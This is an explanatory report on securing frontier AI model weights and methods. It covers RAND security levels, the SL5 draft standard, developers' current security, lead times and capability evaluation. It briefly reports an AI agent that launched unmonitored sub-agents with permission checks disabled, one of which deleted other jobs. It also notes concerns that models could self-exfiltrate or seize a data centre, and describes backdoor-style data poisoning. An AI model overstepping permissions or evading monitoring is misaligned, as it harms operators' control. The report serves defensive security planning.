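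Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But the method can improve every model its new owner trains from then on. A terrorist group without a data centre would therefore gain more from stealing weights, while a major state may find the methods more valuable than any single model.

A company's methods are also much harder to protect than its weights. It can keep the weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Limiting outgoing traffic hardly helps when someone can explain an idea in a few sentences at a party. The main idea behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, is short enough to explain that way.

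The twenty experts who contributed to the May 2025 workshop behind the report consistently named human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, six of them new to the framework, mostly because people can pass on an idea in ways they can't pass on a file. Several of the 44 would work even for an amateur because they depend on the company's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

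The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that no single employee has all of it. This hampers AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. At the highest of the report's five levels, nobody working in one top compartment could also work in another, employees could not work on the insights remotely, and some staff might live on site.

The levels for insights are separate from those for weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably choose, for example, level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. They don't say which methods a company should keep secret, and they think some could be published. If a government required SL5 for weights before a training run, that requirement alone would not stop a rival state from learning how to do the run itself.

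### Is SL4 enough for automated AI research?

RAND doesn't say which models need which level. The choice matters most for models that can automate AI research, and two influential recommendations differ on those models. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need roughly SL4. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, says a primary use for SL5 is protecting a company close to fully automated AI research.

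Anthropic estimates that it would take SL4 security to keep thieves, even state-backed ones, from getting significant help towards causing a catastrophe. thezvi, who criticised much else in the policy, welcomed the choice of SL4.

RAND's findings offer some support for stopping at SL4. SL5 is meant to withstand states' top-priority operations, and there are only a handful of those in the world, so SL4 covers most of what even leading states do. RAND also judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from national security agencies. Requiring SL5 might therefore amount to a ban on training for several years. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker.

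The word "most" is the weak point, because a company whose models can do AI research by themselves is the sort of target on which a state would spend one of its few top-priority operations. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Task Force's first draft standard. They expect more and more of frontier models' value to come from speeding up research inside the company, and less from serving customers. Such models could lead to rapid, self-reinforcing improvement, which gives states a strong reason to steal them or to stop a rival from having them.

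If the Task Force is right about where the value will come from, SL5 also becomes less of a burden. A model that mainly does research for its owner can stay on an isolated network, unlike a chatbot with a billion users.

The Task Force wants SL5 to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as prevent theft, so that an attacker could neither tamper with them nor disable them. In a talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the group, argued that sabotage would matter even if China had caught up and had little left to steal. Once AI does much of the research, she said, a setback at the wrong moment might put a country permanently behind. She didn't know whether the setback would have to last days, weeks or months, so her argument is more a reason for concern than a forecast.

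She also wants companies to treat their own models as a new kind of insider, since they might try to copy themselves out or take control of the data centre. Many of the defences against spies would also help against this, but the draft standard has no measures specific to misaligned AI.

SL5 might not work. Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority state operation. The Task Force also exists to make SL5 possible, so its view of who needs it is unsurprising. But it had help from people inside AI companies. The contributors it thanks include the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, though according to the draft, being listed doesn't mean they agree with everything in it.

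The two recommendations may be closer than they look, because they apply to different stages. Anthropic's threshold is met when the pace of progress doubles, even if people still do much of the work, while the Task Force has in mind a company where AI does nearly all of it. One could accept both by requiring SL4 when the pace doubles and SL5 as full automation approaches. But if a doubled pace soon leads to full automation, a developer that waits until it has SL4 before starting on SL5 will finish too late.

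### How secure are developers now?

Developers seldom say where they stand on RAND's scale. The best-known estimate comes from Thiergart's talk, dated May 30, 2025. She thought that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was her own impression, and she gave no evidence for individual companies, but she was running a group of about 40 people from across the industry at the time, so she was better placed than most to judge.

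Anthropic's description of its own security fits her estimate. Its February 2026 Risk Report describes a programme meant to protect its weights from most attackers without state backing, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The report lists ten main controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to the weights, and a rule that staff computers can run only pre-approved software.

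Three kinds of attacker were outside the programme's scope:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing;
- "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

That last exclusion is large, because RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, who could well have the kind of access Anthropic describes. Judging by the stated scope, Anthropic had most of what SL3 requires against outsiders but fell short against its own staff.

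Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on August 14, 2026 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The scope had not changed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic as writing that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and state attackers with previously unknown methods. Anthropic can't see inside its competitors, so its statement is better evidence about itself than about them. But it had little reason to understate its own security, and the statement puts it at least a full level below the SL4 it recommends for automated research. METR's central estimate for October put the company at about that threshold.

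Anthropic also expects the task to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI is improving faster than defences are, and attackers can use it too. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through the public service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. A developer could therefore add protections every year and still not move up RAND's scale.

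The August report describes two incidents involving access to models and machines, though no weights were stolen in either. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Most of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the access, which it then cut off within 90 minutes.

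In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off and no monitoring, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were missing. They would not have had that sign if the agent had quietly copied data instead, although the limits on outgoing data might still have caught it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably block the permission bypass.

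Evidence from outside the companies' own reports came in October 2026, when the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

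The intrusion shows that a supplier's software could let a small team into part of Anthropic within a day, far less time than RAND allows even the attackers in its SL2 row. It doesn't show that the team could have reached the weights. Anthropic separates its more sensitive networks from the rest to contain such break-ins, and it says the weights were untouched. The case is more informative about the security of methods and people. If Cathedral did read internal messages, a spy could have searched them for research ideas, and salary records would help a spy choose whom to bribe.

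The other case concerns an insider. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on October 9, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Even if the accusation is true, a hidden recorder captures plans and ideas, not terabytes of data, so the case is weak evidence about whether an employee could steal a model. It does fit the warning from RAND's experts that insiders are a significant risk and that valuable knowledge can leak through conversation. One arrest can't show how common such attempts are, since successful ones may never be discovered.

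## Why does strong security take years to build?

Anthropic's security is at least one level below what it recommends for automated research, and money alone won't close the gap quickly. Engineers have to design some of the missing protections into buildings and chips from the start. For a few other protections, nobody yet knows what would work.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues concentrates on requirements that a developer has to plan for years ahead, in five areas: buildings, networks, chips, staff and suppliers. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft leaves out many ordinary controls that SL5 also needs, so a company could meet every requirement in it and still not reach SL5.

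### Buildings

Computers give off faint radio signals, and a skilled eavesdropper nearby can sometimes use them to work out what the machines are processing. Sounds and small changes in the power supply can leak information too. The draft therefore puts every computer with network access to protected information inside a "red zone". Builders would follow the American rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms that hold secret intelligence.

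The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone form an unbroken barrier, and pipes, cables and air ducts must pass through it without leaving gaps. The zone has no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must cut the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

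All this is much easier to include in a new building than to add to an existing one. Shielding leaks if it has a gap, so builders adding it to a finished data centre would have to get behind racks, cooling pipes and power lines, probably with the machines switched off.

SCIFs are the nearest comparison for timing, although most are far smaller than a data centre. Adamo Security, an American company that builds them, says even the smallest projects very rarely get through the process in less than six months. It warns that radio shielding materials have some of the longest delays and that a design change can restart the wait. Final approval can take from a few weeks to a few years, according to the company's *How to cross the finish line with your SCIF or SAPF project*, though the owner can start using the building under an interim approval. Adamo Security has a commercial reason to urge early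 planning, but it also has direct experience of the work.

The draft lets the company's own chief security officer approve the building, so the company doesn't have to wait for a government inspector. That could save a lot of time, but Thiergart and colleagues don't know how much assurance self-approval would give.

A frontier data centre would be a much bigger job than any of this. In 2025, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weight security, judged in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a state's top-priority operations. Nevo expects full-scale Security Level 5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

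### Networks

The SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. It covers training, research and the company's own use of its models. The machines that handle the weights sit in smaller, stricter areas of the network called weight enclaves. Software can run in an enclave only after someone has tested it and signed it cryptographically, which lets the machine check that nobody has altered it since. Researchers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, but they have more freedom in the rest of the network, where AI systems can also run experiments in confined environments.

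Disconnecting a network from the internet is quick, but getting everything to work afterwards takes much longer. Modern software constantly fetches updates, code libraries and data from the internet, and engineers have to replace each of those connections with something inside the isolated network. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

Companies also have no proven design to copy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of AI training, and concludes that the standards suit ordinary data centres, where the main task is to inspect traffic going in and out. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between the machines, so fast that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up, and disconnecting a suspect machine can waste expensive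 computing time. The foundation recommends adapting existing standards, as Thiergart and colleagues did to build theirs. Until a standard for AI data centres exists, companies have to improvise many of their controls.

The air gap can also affect where a company trains its models. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. That limit protects the weights even if every other defence fails, but it hinders training runs spread over several sites. The sites have to keep their copies of the model synchronized, and the updates they exchange can be as large as the model itself. For example, if the limit were low enough that copying out the weights would take a year, sending an uncompressed update of the same size would also take a year.

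Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks or similar media. They accept that this may make training across sites impossible. They mention one speculative workaround, in which each site does its own reinforcement learning and exchanges updates by disk once a day. A company needs to know whether such a workaround is feasible before it decides where to build, since it can't move a data centre afterwards.

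### Chips

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, have to process the weights unencrypted. If the host, the computer that controls an accelerator, can read the accelerator's memory, an attacker who takes over the host can copy the model.

SL5 would take that power away from the host. The accelerator would control which parts of its memory the host could read. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before the host could access them. Each chip would also have a built-in secret key to prove its identity, and it would encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, refuse unsigned code and detect physical tampering.

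The chips on sale when the draft came out in March 2026 didn't do all of this. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation still depended on a protected area of the host's processor. Commercial chip makers also didn't design for physical attacks, which is reasonable for most customers but not for a company that expects spies in the building.

Even a chip that runs only approved operations can leak data. An attacker who controls the host might combine many small operations, each authorised and harmless on its own, into a sequence that sends out data. One remedy is for the chip's built-in software to check the order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another is to allow only larger blocks of operations that someone has already checked as a whole. Companies could do that without the chip maker's help, but it would make the software more complicated.

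Most of the other features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the chip maker sends the finished design to the factory. An AI company that wants them must persuade its supplier to include them while the supplier is still planning the chip, then wait for design, manufacture, testing and installation. Thiergart and colleagues estimate only that hardware security features take "years to develop", which is too vague for a project plan. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

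AI companies have less control over the security of the hardware they buy than over the security of their own buildings. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that few companies sell the main kinds of AI hardware, which weakens buyers' bargaining position. A chip maker with more orders than it can fill has little reason to delay a product to add a security feature that only a few customers want.

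### Staff

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels according to how much access they give. Everyone fills in a private version of the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances, and people at the two highest levels are also interviewed, along with their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a red zone unescorted, and at least two of them must be there at all times.

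A company that leaves vetting employees until the last moment still needs investigators, legal advice and a monitoring team before it can vet anyone properly. Its unvetted employees may also already know most of what it wants to protect.

Government clearances give a rough idea of how long thorough checks take. ClearanceJobs reports that a Top Secret clearance now takes 243 days on average, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, in which officials decide whether to grant it. Older figures usually covered only the fastest 90% of cases. By that measure, the average was 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Because the measures differ, the two averages don't show that the process has slowed.

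The investigation stage of US security vetting has become faster. PAC's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a progress report from the council that oversees the reform of US vetting, puts investigations for the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases at 57 days in early 2026, the quickest in over a decade. But applicants must then wait for a decision, which on average takes longer than the investigation.

Waiting eight months to vet a new engineer is slow, but it is well short of years, and a company can vet many people at once. A private company might also be faster than the government because it has no national backlog. Staff vetting would take years mainly if private checks were not good enough and the company needed classified contracts or a new law to get the government's help.

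### Suppliers and outside data

If an attacker can alter a chip in the factory, every protection in the finished chip becomes suspect. The draft therefore calls for companies to list their suppliers, assess them continuously, and pass security requirements down to the suppliers' own suppliers. It also calls for them to find more than one source for critical parts where possible, test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and inspect important hardware with methods such as X-rays.

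A company has to do much of this before it places its orders. Once it has filled a data centre with chips from a supplier it doesn't trust, it can only replace them or inspect them, and inspection may miss problems. The draft doesn't estimate how long the work would take. Tracing components and approving new suppliers would probably take months for most parts, but a company can't create a second maker of leading AI chips by itself.

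Training data also comes from outside, and an attacker can hide malicious content in it. A poisoned document might teach a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, and a piece of malicious code might fool an AI system that reviews software. Under the draft, all outside data goes first to a separate holding area, where automated tools screen it and people review what the tools flag. Building the holding area takes only ordinary engineering, but no known method reliably detects malicious content written by a skilled attacker.

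### The slowest chain

Companies can work on all five areas at once, so the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Project managers call this chain the critical path. If the areas take c₁ to c₅ months and the company then needs a months to install and test everything together, the lead time is

L = max(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅) + a.

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Only the eight months for vetting is close to a real figure, the average time to get a Top Secret clearance. Slack is how long an area can be delayed without delaying the whole project.

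| Area | Illustrative steps, in months | Total | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Agree on features (6), design (18), make and test (12) | 36 | 0 |
| Buildings | Plan (6), order materials and build (14), inspect (4) | 24 | 12 |
| Suppliers | Trace components (6), approve new suppliers (12) | 18 | 18 |
| Staff | Set up a vetting team (6), vet people (8) | 14 | 22 |
| Network | Design and test a prototype (10) | 10 | 26 |

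Installing and testing everything takes another four months, so the whole project takes 40 months. Cutting construction from 24 months to 12 would not shorten the project, because the chips would not be ready any sooner. Halving the time for staff vetting would not shorten it either.

Halving the 36 months for the chips saves 12 months rather than 18, because the buildings then become the slowest part at 24 months. The project would still take 28 months, and to go any faster, the company would also have to speed up construction.

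A company might therefore spend heavily on guards, background checks and construction without finishing any sooner. In this example the chips cause the delay, and they are also the part the company controls least. It could try to do without some of the chip features, but it would then have to show that other defences made up for them.

Slack also protects against bad estimates. Suppose the company started work on each of the five areas as late as possible, leaving no slack, and each had an 80% chance of finishing on time. If the delays were independent, the chance of all five finishing on time would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

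The formula assumes that each area has its own staff. If the same security engineers have to design the network and test the chips, they can't do both at once, and the project takes longer than its slowest part. Security specialists qualified for this work are scarce at any company, and Anthropic changed its 2026 plans for a similar reason.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates and a log of changes. One goal was "moonshot" security research, which included building a mock research environment with extreme security. Phase 1 was due on May 15, 2026. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30 so that the people involved could work on a broader goal of hardening its systems, which it thought would do more for safety.

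The company may well have been right, because fixing many ordinary weaknesses protects the models it already has. But the slowest work lost four and a half months. At the current pace, the length of tasks that models can handle more than doubles in that time.

Anthropic raised the doubt about isolated networks in the same update. It was concerned because powerful AI might arrive within those one to two years, but it still planned to finish Phase 1 and hoped to have a better-founded view afterwards.

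On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the goal. It had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and studied which systems would take longest to adapt to an air gap. Most of the effort went into running real workloads in these environments to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. Anthropic had not focused on matching physical controls because it prioritized other work.

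The prototypes help a company learn which tools stop working behind an air gap, so it can start replacing them. But they test whether researchers could work under such conditions, and provide little evidence about whether a spy could get in. Anthropic has since begun putting some of the controls it identified into production, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

A second moonshot project went more smoothly. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights, which would help reveal tampering. As part of this work, it began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. The project needed no new buildings or chips from a supplier, which may help explain why it reached real systems sooner.

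Anthropic's broader hardening goal is to make a strong majority of the improvements on its list by July 1, 2027. The amount of work has grown since the company started. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platforms in them, because it is building more data centres of its own.

Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of the roadmap's goals by then, but the hardening goal has a later date. Hardening would make theft more difficult, but Anthropic doesn't claim in the roadmap that it would achieve SL4 or SL5. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed plans, so other developers may be further behind without outsiders knowing.

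### What remains unsolved

Thiergart and colleagues identify three questions that could change the whole design. One is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to detect a government's spies, using only questionnaires, interviews and whatever records it can lawfully obtain. Privacy law in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees. There is no agreed way to give foreign staff equivalent checks, which could affect many of AI companies' best researchers because these companies recruit worldwide.

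Another uncertainty is whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data. The draft tells companies to invest in research, but that research may not produce an answer by 2029, or at all. A company could reduce the danger by letting in less outside data, but it would then have less to train on and its staff would have fewer tools.

The draft calls for at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on every connection between sites, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure this would stop a leading state. If it wouldn't, companies would have to move large amounts of data on disks or keep each training run at one site.

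SL5 may also be unattainable, as some of RAND's experts thought. Their view is reasonable because the company has to protect the file while using it for years, and an attacker needs to find only one weak spot.

SL5 might also be possible in theory but never achieved in practice. Isolation and strict rules for suppliers are expensive and inconvenient, and organisations that find a requirement too burdensome often adopt a weaker version and treat it as equivalent. A company could then claim to have reached SL5 without having the protection SL5 is meant to provide.

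The work is still worth doing despite both objections. SL5 was never meant to guarantee that theft is impossible, and a theft that takes a state three years and many people is much less likely than one that takes a month. Enclaves, better chips and tighter access also help against weaker attackers. But the objections matter for a rule that forbids training until a company has SL5. Such a rule would be a permanent ban if SL5 is unattainable, and it would protect very little if companies could meet it with a weak imitation. Waiting to see whether a theft happens is also a poor way to tell a strong system from a weak one, because the best thieves leave no trace.

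### Why companies don't start sooner

Developers could begin the slow parts early if they know what those are, but in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the present path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI automates AI research. The institute has an interest in the problem because it hosts the Task Force, but Nevo's analysis gives reasons to think the forecast is right.

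AI companies have a strong incentive to protect their intellectual property. Nevo argues that they will still spend too little on security, because a company bears only part of the harm from a break-in. A foreign state might plant a hidden weakness in a model and save it for a war. This wouldn't affect the company's profits until then, and most of the damage would fall on other people.

Suppose that a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and that a $1 billion security project would lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. The project is worth 0.05 × $10 billion = $0.5 billion to the company, which is half its cost. It is worth 0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion to society as a whole, which is five times its cost. A company that considers only its own finances will reject the project, even if its managers judge the risk perfectly.

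Competition makes this worse. A developer that invests heavily in security while its rivals don't may fall behind them, which Nevo describes as a race to the bottom. Much of what it gives up is research speed. Under the SL5 draft, an engineer who wants to try an idea on the weights has to wait for someone to test and sign the code. If such rules slowed research by 20% (another invented figure), the company would lose more than two months of progress every year, and spending more money wouldn't necessarily get that time back.

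Nevo found that the companies' own promises showed signs of underinvestment. In 2025, Google DeepMind's plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties called only for SL2, the second-lowest security level. OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measures, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI has since added requirements for its most capable models, but its earlier position shows how little the companies were promising when the security work that takes years needed to begin.

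Defenders also tend to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers. An attacker can try an AI hacking tool the day it appears, but a company usually has to evaluate a defensive tool, approve it, coordinate between departments and install it on critical systems without breaking them. Some of that caution is sensible, since a faulty security update can shut down a company's computers.

Nevo concluded in 2025 that even if American national security depended tomorrow on protecting these systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do so. Weak incentives explain some of that delay. Looking at a security problem that almost everyone agrees is urgent helps show how much of the delay remains when incentives are strong.

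### Replacing vulnerable cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used across the internet. Each company made the discovery independently. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, according to the extracts in DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*, so repairing one program won't remove them. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and doesn't share these weaknesses.

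OpenAI and Anthropic are replacing vulnerable cryptography in their own systems under better conditions than most security upgrades have. Replacement standards already exist, the US government wants everyone to hurry, and the two rivals know the danger at first hand and have agreed to move together. They still expect to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. That could be almost seven months after the announcement, and they had already known about the weaknesses for some time.

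Their previous plan was to finish "several years out". If they meet the new date, much of the old schedule must have reflected low priority rather than the time the work required. The new date is evidence against treating every long lead time as fixed, but it is only a plan so far. The two companies also have more control over their own software than over chip design or the delivery of shielding.

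Governments are allowing much longer for their wider transitions to post-quantum cryptography. Smout reports in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre aims to move the most important services by 2031 and everything else by 2035. Its chief technology officer thinks this is fast enough to manage the risk, though he wants organisations that can move sooner to do so. Earlier in the year, the US government had brought its deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. A large government has many more old systems than an AI company, and it can't easily switch them off while it replaces them.

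Hardware is also the slowest part of the transition to post-quantum cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that hardware roots of trust, the components a device uses to check that its software is genuine, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Owners may have to replace the equipment, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* notes would be costly.

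SL5 would make AI companies depend heavily on protections built into their chips. Its accelerators accept only firmware (their built-in software) signed by the manufacturer, and they check the signatures with keys embedded in the chip at the factory. If someone breaks the signature method, an attacker could forge an update and switch off the chip's other protections. The company might then have to buy new accelerators and wait for them.

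Choosing a post-quantum method reduces that danger but doesn't remove it. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased Claude model had found a new theoretical attack on mathematics related to two of the post-quantum standards. The attack is far from practical. The experts who examined it advised organisations to continue switching to post-quantum methods, and urged them to build systems that can change methods later. To follow this advice, chip designers must include spare memory and processing power for algorithms they may not yet know.

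## What would a dangerous-capability evaluation have to show before training?

The security a training run needs depends on what the finished model will be able to do, which the developer has to judge before the model exists. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has delayed pre-training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January while it strengthens its safeguards. Any assessment of that model made now has to use indirect evidence.

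### Evidence about a model that doesn't exist

The most obvious evidence comes from earlier models, which developers can test thoroughly. If the last model was far below a capability threshold and the next run is only somewhat larger, the new model will probably stay below the threshold too. But this prediction depends on knowing the trend, and a company's strongest models may be unreleased. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace, but that the pace had risen when unreleased models were included. A forecaster who assumed a single jump would have underestimated the next model.

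A developer can also train a series of smaller models with the same methods, test each one and extrapolate the results to the larger model. This works for abilities that improve smoothly with size. It fails when the small models can't do the task at all, because scores of zero can't be used to predict how large a model must be to succeed.

Steady progress on the steps of a task can look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete it. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 67% at 98%. Testers could see the progress much earlier by scoring each step separately, but only if they know what the steps are.

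People can make forecasts using information that a curve leaves out, such as planned changes to the training method. Under its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic was to produce internal forecasts before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next danger level. The forecasts informed executives but didn't commit the company to anything.

Such forecasts can be badly wrong. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up about 1.9 times. A threshold 24 months away at the old pace would be more than 18 months away at 1.3 times that pace, but less than 13 months away at 1.9 times. An error of this size would cut preparation time by about half a year, though one miss doesn't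 show that forecasters are always too low.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, are the only direct evidence of what a new model can do, and they don't exist until the run has started. They can look weaker than the finished model because they haven't had the fine-tuning (extra training for particular uses) that helps a model follow instructions and use tools. Anthropic planned in 2023 to fine-tune checkpoints for testing, but this takes time, and the main run may continue meanwhile.

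Anthropic's 2024 policy included a quicker method. Once Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it would compare later checkpoints with that model. If a checkpoint was at least as capable, training would pause until the security was ready. This comparison avoids measuring the danger directly, but it could miss a new model that is weaker overall and still better at biology. Anthropic hoped to track capability with tests weighted towards relevant fields such as coding and science, though it called this an open research question.

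### From a score to a decision

Whichever model the testers use, the company has to connect the score to a possible catastrophe through a series of assumptions before it can decide whether to go ahead. The table lists these assumptions for a hypothetical test of whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon.

| Part of the argument | In this example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
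| Threat scenario | Someone with basic scientific training tries to make the weapon. | The real attacker uses a route that nobody considered. |
| Step where the model helps | The model works out why a laboratory procedure failed. | Something else was holding attackers back. |
| Test tasks | The model diagnoses failures in similar but harmless procedures. | Written descriptions leave out the hard part, such as handling the materials. |
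| Elicitation | Testers remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it and give it tools. | An attacker finds a better method than the testers did. |
| Threshold | Concern begins when the model matches an experienced technician on half the tasks. | Attackers need much less help than that, or much more. |
| Margin for error | The alarm goes off at a lower score, to allow for later improvement. | The next model improves by more than the margin. |

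Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, staff had to put most of this reasoning in writing. They had to map the likely threats, test for the skills involved, try hard to bring those skills out and informally forecast later improvement. They also had to make a compelling case that no untested scenario carried a substantial risk. Tests can't show this, and expert opinion may not settle it either. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) notes that specialists reasonably disagree over which risks to prioritise, even in relatively established areas such as biological and chemical weapons.

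Even if six assumptions each had a 90% chance of being right, independently of one another, the chance that all six were right would be only about 53% (0.9⁶).

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A single success shows that a model can do a task, provided it didn't cheat or remember the answer from its training data. Failures are harder to interpret, because a different prompt, a new tool or further training might have produced a success. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was not yet possible to establish a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. In 2024, it added that there is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous capability and training the model to have it.

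If a model is stolen, how much it would cost the thief to give it a dangerous ability matters more than whether it already had that ability. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model counted as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost could make it dangerous. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the limit would be $5 million. The 2024 policy replaced the percentage with the effort a realistic attacker could make, which fits the threat better but leaves more to judgement.

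Nobody can prove that a capability is absent, so a developer has to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, if staff couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had passed it.

That policy acknowledged that there might be a substantial period when Anthropic could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. During that period, the company might pay for protections it didn't need. Stricter access rules would add a modest cost, but a new data centre would be very expensive, so a cautious rule costs most for the safeguards that take longest to put in place.

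### What 300 failures would show

Testers can at least put a number on how reassuring a run of failures is. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 30 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing only failures is (1 − p)³⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%. For n attempts,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

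| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that fails all 30 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of almost one in ten. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. If an expert needs two hours to grade each attempt, grading them all would take 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person.

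Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. A hacker who runs a tool 300 times, with a 1% chance of success each time, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once and can usually see right away which attempt worked. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory might be able to try only a few times and might not know why those attempts failed.

The 300 attempts also have to be independent. A test might give a model ten tries at each of 30 tasks, but models often succeed every time on one task and fail every time on another, as GPT-5 did in METR's measurements. If every task is like this, ten tries provide no more information than one, and the upper limit goes back to nearly 10%.

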